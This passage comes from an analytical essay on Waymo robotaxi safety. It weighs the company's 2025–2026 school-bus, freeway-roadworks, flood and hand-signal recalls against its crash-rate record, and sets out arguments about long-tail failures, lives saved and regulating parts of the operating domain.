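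Both claims can be true while the problem persists. If the cars meet 2,000 stopped buses a week, the fewest that "thousands" allows, they would meet about 72,000 in a 36-week school year, and 25 violations would be one for about every 2,900 buses. Human drivers may do worse. In Austin, five of them passed the same bus as a Waymo car. But the 25 are only the violations that two school districts recorded, and the true number could be much higher.

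The original fix may have worked despite the later incidents. In the January 12 incident, a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer, which is a different fault with the same result. If the other incidents also had new causes, Waymo may have fixed the fault it found and left several others undiscovered. NHTSA's query should help settle this because it covers the causes as well as the remedy.

### Closed lanes, hand signals and floods

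Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks followed a similar course. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

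Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 of them and resumed freeway trips on June 25. The updated software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the cars down inside them.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, a Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder of another freeway to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Because of these incidents, California banned Waymo from its freeways until the company corrects the problems. Waymo had offered freeway trips in five areas before it suspended them all (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

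Waymo filed two more recalls that month, each covering 4,488 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None of the 11 led to a collision. This is only somewhat reassuring, because even if one in five such incidents ended in a collision, 11 without one would not be very surprising.

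The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision occurred. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

An earlier recall concerned floods. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places where floods were likely while engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

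| Situation | First event given | First remedy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | September 2025 | Software, November 2025 | Most identified incidents came later |
| Flooded faster roads | April 2026 | Limits on where and when cars drive | Permanent fix still in development in May 2026 |
| Freeway roadworks | April 2026 | Limits, then software in June 2026 | 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November |
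| Police hand signals | Collision, date not given | Software, November 2026 | Too early to tell |

### Are the surprises running out?

If serious harm had a very heavy tail, more miles and new cities should bring a growing fleet into dangerous situations it had never met, and the rate of serious crashes should stay high or jump with each expansion. Waymo's figures show neither pattern. Its cars have had no serious crashes in Austin and Atlanta, the two areas with the fewest miles, where human drivers would have had between five and six over the same distance. The chance of having none at the human rate is about 0.4%.

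The gap has also lasted. Jang cites an early study that found Waymo's injury crash rate was 80% below the human rate after 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% reported after 38 times as many miles. Crashes in which an airbag deployed have become rarer. A worked example on Waymo's site uses an earlier total of 34 in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The current total implies about 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though Waymo sometimes changes its methods, which could explain part of it.

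These results cover surface streets in five areas, while Paoletto says that Waymo now operates in 15 cities. The results also reflect the company's practice of withdrawing its cars from places where they perform badly. Within those limits, they are good evidence that rare situations, taken together, have seldom caused serious injuries. They provide little evidence about the risk of a single fault injuring many people in one day, because that has not happened to the fleet.

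At least two of Waymo's recall remedies didn't fully fix the fault, which counts against the assumption in Koopman's arithmetic that engineers fix each fault once they have seen it. The company's filings describe at least 13 entries into freeway construction zones between April 11 and May 18, and 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. The two periods are about equally long, and the number of cars under recall had grown by only 16%. Without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period, outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell, but the software update clearly didn't bring it close to zero.

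School buses and roadworks are not especially rare, either. If Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, the company must have plenty of examples of them. In its filings, Waymo attributes both problems to a conflict between two sensible aims. Near a school bus, the cars were supposed to stay stopped but also to keep out of the bus's way. On the freeway, they were supposed to avoid construction zones but also to avoid other hazards. In the flood, the car detected the water and still drove in. The rare part seems to have been a combination of circumstances in which the car put the wrong aim first.

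More recordings of school buses would help only if they included those combinations, and fixing one conflict can leave others in place. The school bus problem also supports the earlier warning that familiar parts can combine into an unfamiliar problem, even for a company with hundreds of millions of miles of experience.

### Counting kinds of failure against miles

Recalls and crash rates can't show whether new kinds of failure are running out. A more direct test would plot the number of distinct kinds seen so far against the miles driven. The curve would flatten if few kinds were left to find and keep climbing if there were many.

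The table gives the expected number of new kinds of surprise in each successive 100 million miles, assuming a car meets one surprise per million miles. The first and last columns use Koopman's two examples, and the middle one uses a Zipf distribution with β = 1.25.

| Miles | 100 equally common kinds | Zipf, β = 1.25 | 100,000 equally common kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 million | 63 | 53 | 100 |
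| Second 100 million | 23 | 40 | 100 |
| Third 100 million | 9 | 36 | 100 |
| Fourth 100 million | 3 | 34 | 100 |

The short list and the Zipf list produce similar numbers of new kinds of failure in the first 100 million miles, but in the third 100 million the Zipf list produces four times as many. Waymo has driven nearly that far, so it may have enough data to tell them apart. The test works whether or not engineers fix what they find, because it counts only the first appearance of each kind. If a fix also prevents related failures that haven't happened yet, the curve will flatten sooner, which is just as good for safety as a short list.

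Public recalls are a poor substitute for this data. Regulators act when they see a pattern, so a failure that happens only once rarely leads to a recall, yet one-off failures are the ones that reveal a long tail. Recalls also come late. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* describes a 2025 recall that followed 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, so a curve based on recall dates would put that failure at the wrong mileage.

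Federal crash reports cover more events, and Jang assembled 2,450 of them from 2021 to 2026. But a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in a crash report. Jang also sorted the crashes into the government's standard types, which describe how vehicles collide, so the number of types can't keep growing however strange the causes become.

The test therefore needs the company's internal records and rules set before anyone examines them. The most important rule is what counts as one kind of failure, which affects this curve just as it affects the Good–Turing estimate. Passing a stopped bus could count as one kind or several, such as a wrong guess about being in the way and a wrong answer from a remote agent. The best rule would group failures that the same fix would cure. An outside panel would decide which failures those are, since the company would benefit from putting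 more failures in each group.

The company would also have to record harmless failures as carefully in the early years as in the later ones. Otherwise, better monitoring could be mistaken for an increase in problems. It would need to plot failures caused by software updates separately, because they reflect faults engineers introduced rather than new situations on the road. It would also need to separate failures on newly opened freeways or in new cities, where distribution shift could make the curve rise again after it had flattened elsewhere.

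A second count would measure repairs by comparing how often each kind of failure happened before and after its fix, per encounter with the relevant situation, such as a stopped bus or a freeway closure. If new kinds of failure became scarce and old ones rarely returned, the surprises would be running out, but if the old ones kept returning, Waymo's problem would be its repairs rather than the length of the tail. The public record fits poor repairs at least as well as it fits a long list of different kinds of failure, but it is too selective to decide between them.

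### The case from lives saved

At the benchmark rates, human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have had 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than Waymo did, and 841 more with injuries of any kind. If people would otherwise have made those trips in ordinary cars, dozens more would have been seriously injured had the service been delayed until it handled school buses perfectly. The school bus violations that the delay would have prevented are not known to have injured anyone. Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which deploying automated cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones.

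One objection is that cheap robotaxis could increase traffic so much that total harm rises even as harm per mile falls. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but this understates its case. At 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced before injury crashes increased. Koopman's version of the objection is harder to dismiss where robotaxis draw passengers from buses and trains, which are safer than cars.

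Lives saved are a strong argument for Waymo's service as a whole, but regulators usually have narrower choices than allowing all of its driving or none. The school district in Austin asked for a pause only around schools at certain times of day. If that driving made up 2% of Waymo's miles, stopping it would have reduced the number of serious crashes avoided from 55 to about 54.

### Harm that falls on particular people

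Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that causing less harm overall than human drivers is only one of several requirements for an automated car. Another is that it should not shift risk onto an identifiable group, especially a vulnerable one. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses, which few people would accept.

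Waymo's figures show no sign of such a shift among pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, who all have far fewer injury crashes with its cars. Smaller groups are harder to assess. If 1% of the serious crashes in the human benchmark involve road workers, showing that a robotaxi is no more dangerous to them would take about 1.4 billion miles without a serious crash involving a road worker. The comparison leaves out road workers on freeways, who are at particular risk from cars that drive into closed lanes. Investigators can't wait for enough crash data on such groups, so they have to look at how the car behaves.

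Koopman and Widen also argue that a good average should not excuse negligent driving. A court doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone just because the driver's record was otherwise perfect, and they would hold a computer, and the company behind it, to the same standard. NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica in January 2026 was cautious enough for a street with young children around at drop-off time. Waymo emphasised how much the car had slowed before the impact. Both the caution and the braking matter, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with.

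Negligence is hard to judge in a fleet, because a record that looks reckless for one driver can look careful for 3,000. Waymo's cars received 12 citations for passing school buses in seven weeks, and a person with that record would probably lose their licence. But the cars drove about 14 million miles in that time, so they received one citation per 1.2 million miles, or about one every 85 years of driving for an average American.

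The per-mile rate is the fairer measure of how dangerous the cars were. Once a company knows about a fault, however, it can no longer be compared to thousands of separate drivers. Nobody can predict which human driver will miss a stop arm tomorrow, but Waymo knew that all its cars shared the same flaw and could decide where they drove until it was fixed. That decision could be called negligent even if the cars are safer than human drivers on average.

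Koopman would have regulators set a separate minimum standard for each requirement, including overall harm, obedience to traffic laws, risk to particular groups and freedom from known defects. A car would have to meet them all, and doing well on one could not make up for failing another. This rule could do serious harm if it applied to a whole service. Regulators would have to remove a car with 95% fewer serious crashes from every street because of an unsolved problem on freeways, and people would go back to driving themselves.

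The rule makes more sense when regulators apply it to each part of the operating domain. California did roughly this in November 2026, when it closed its freeways to Waymo's driverless cars and left the city streets open. Waymo had good evidence of safety on city streets but little on freeways, where its cars also had a fault that it had already failed to fix.
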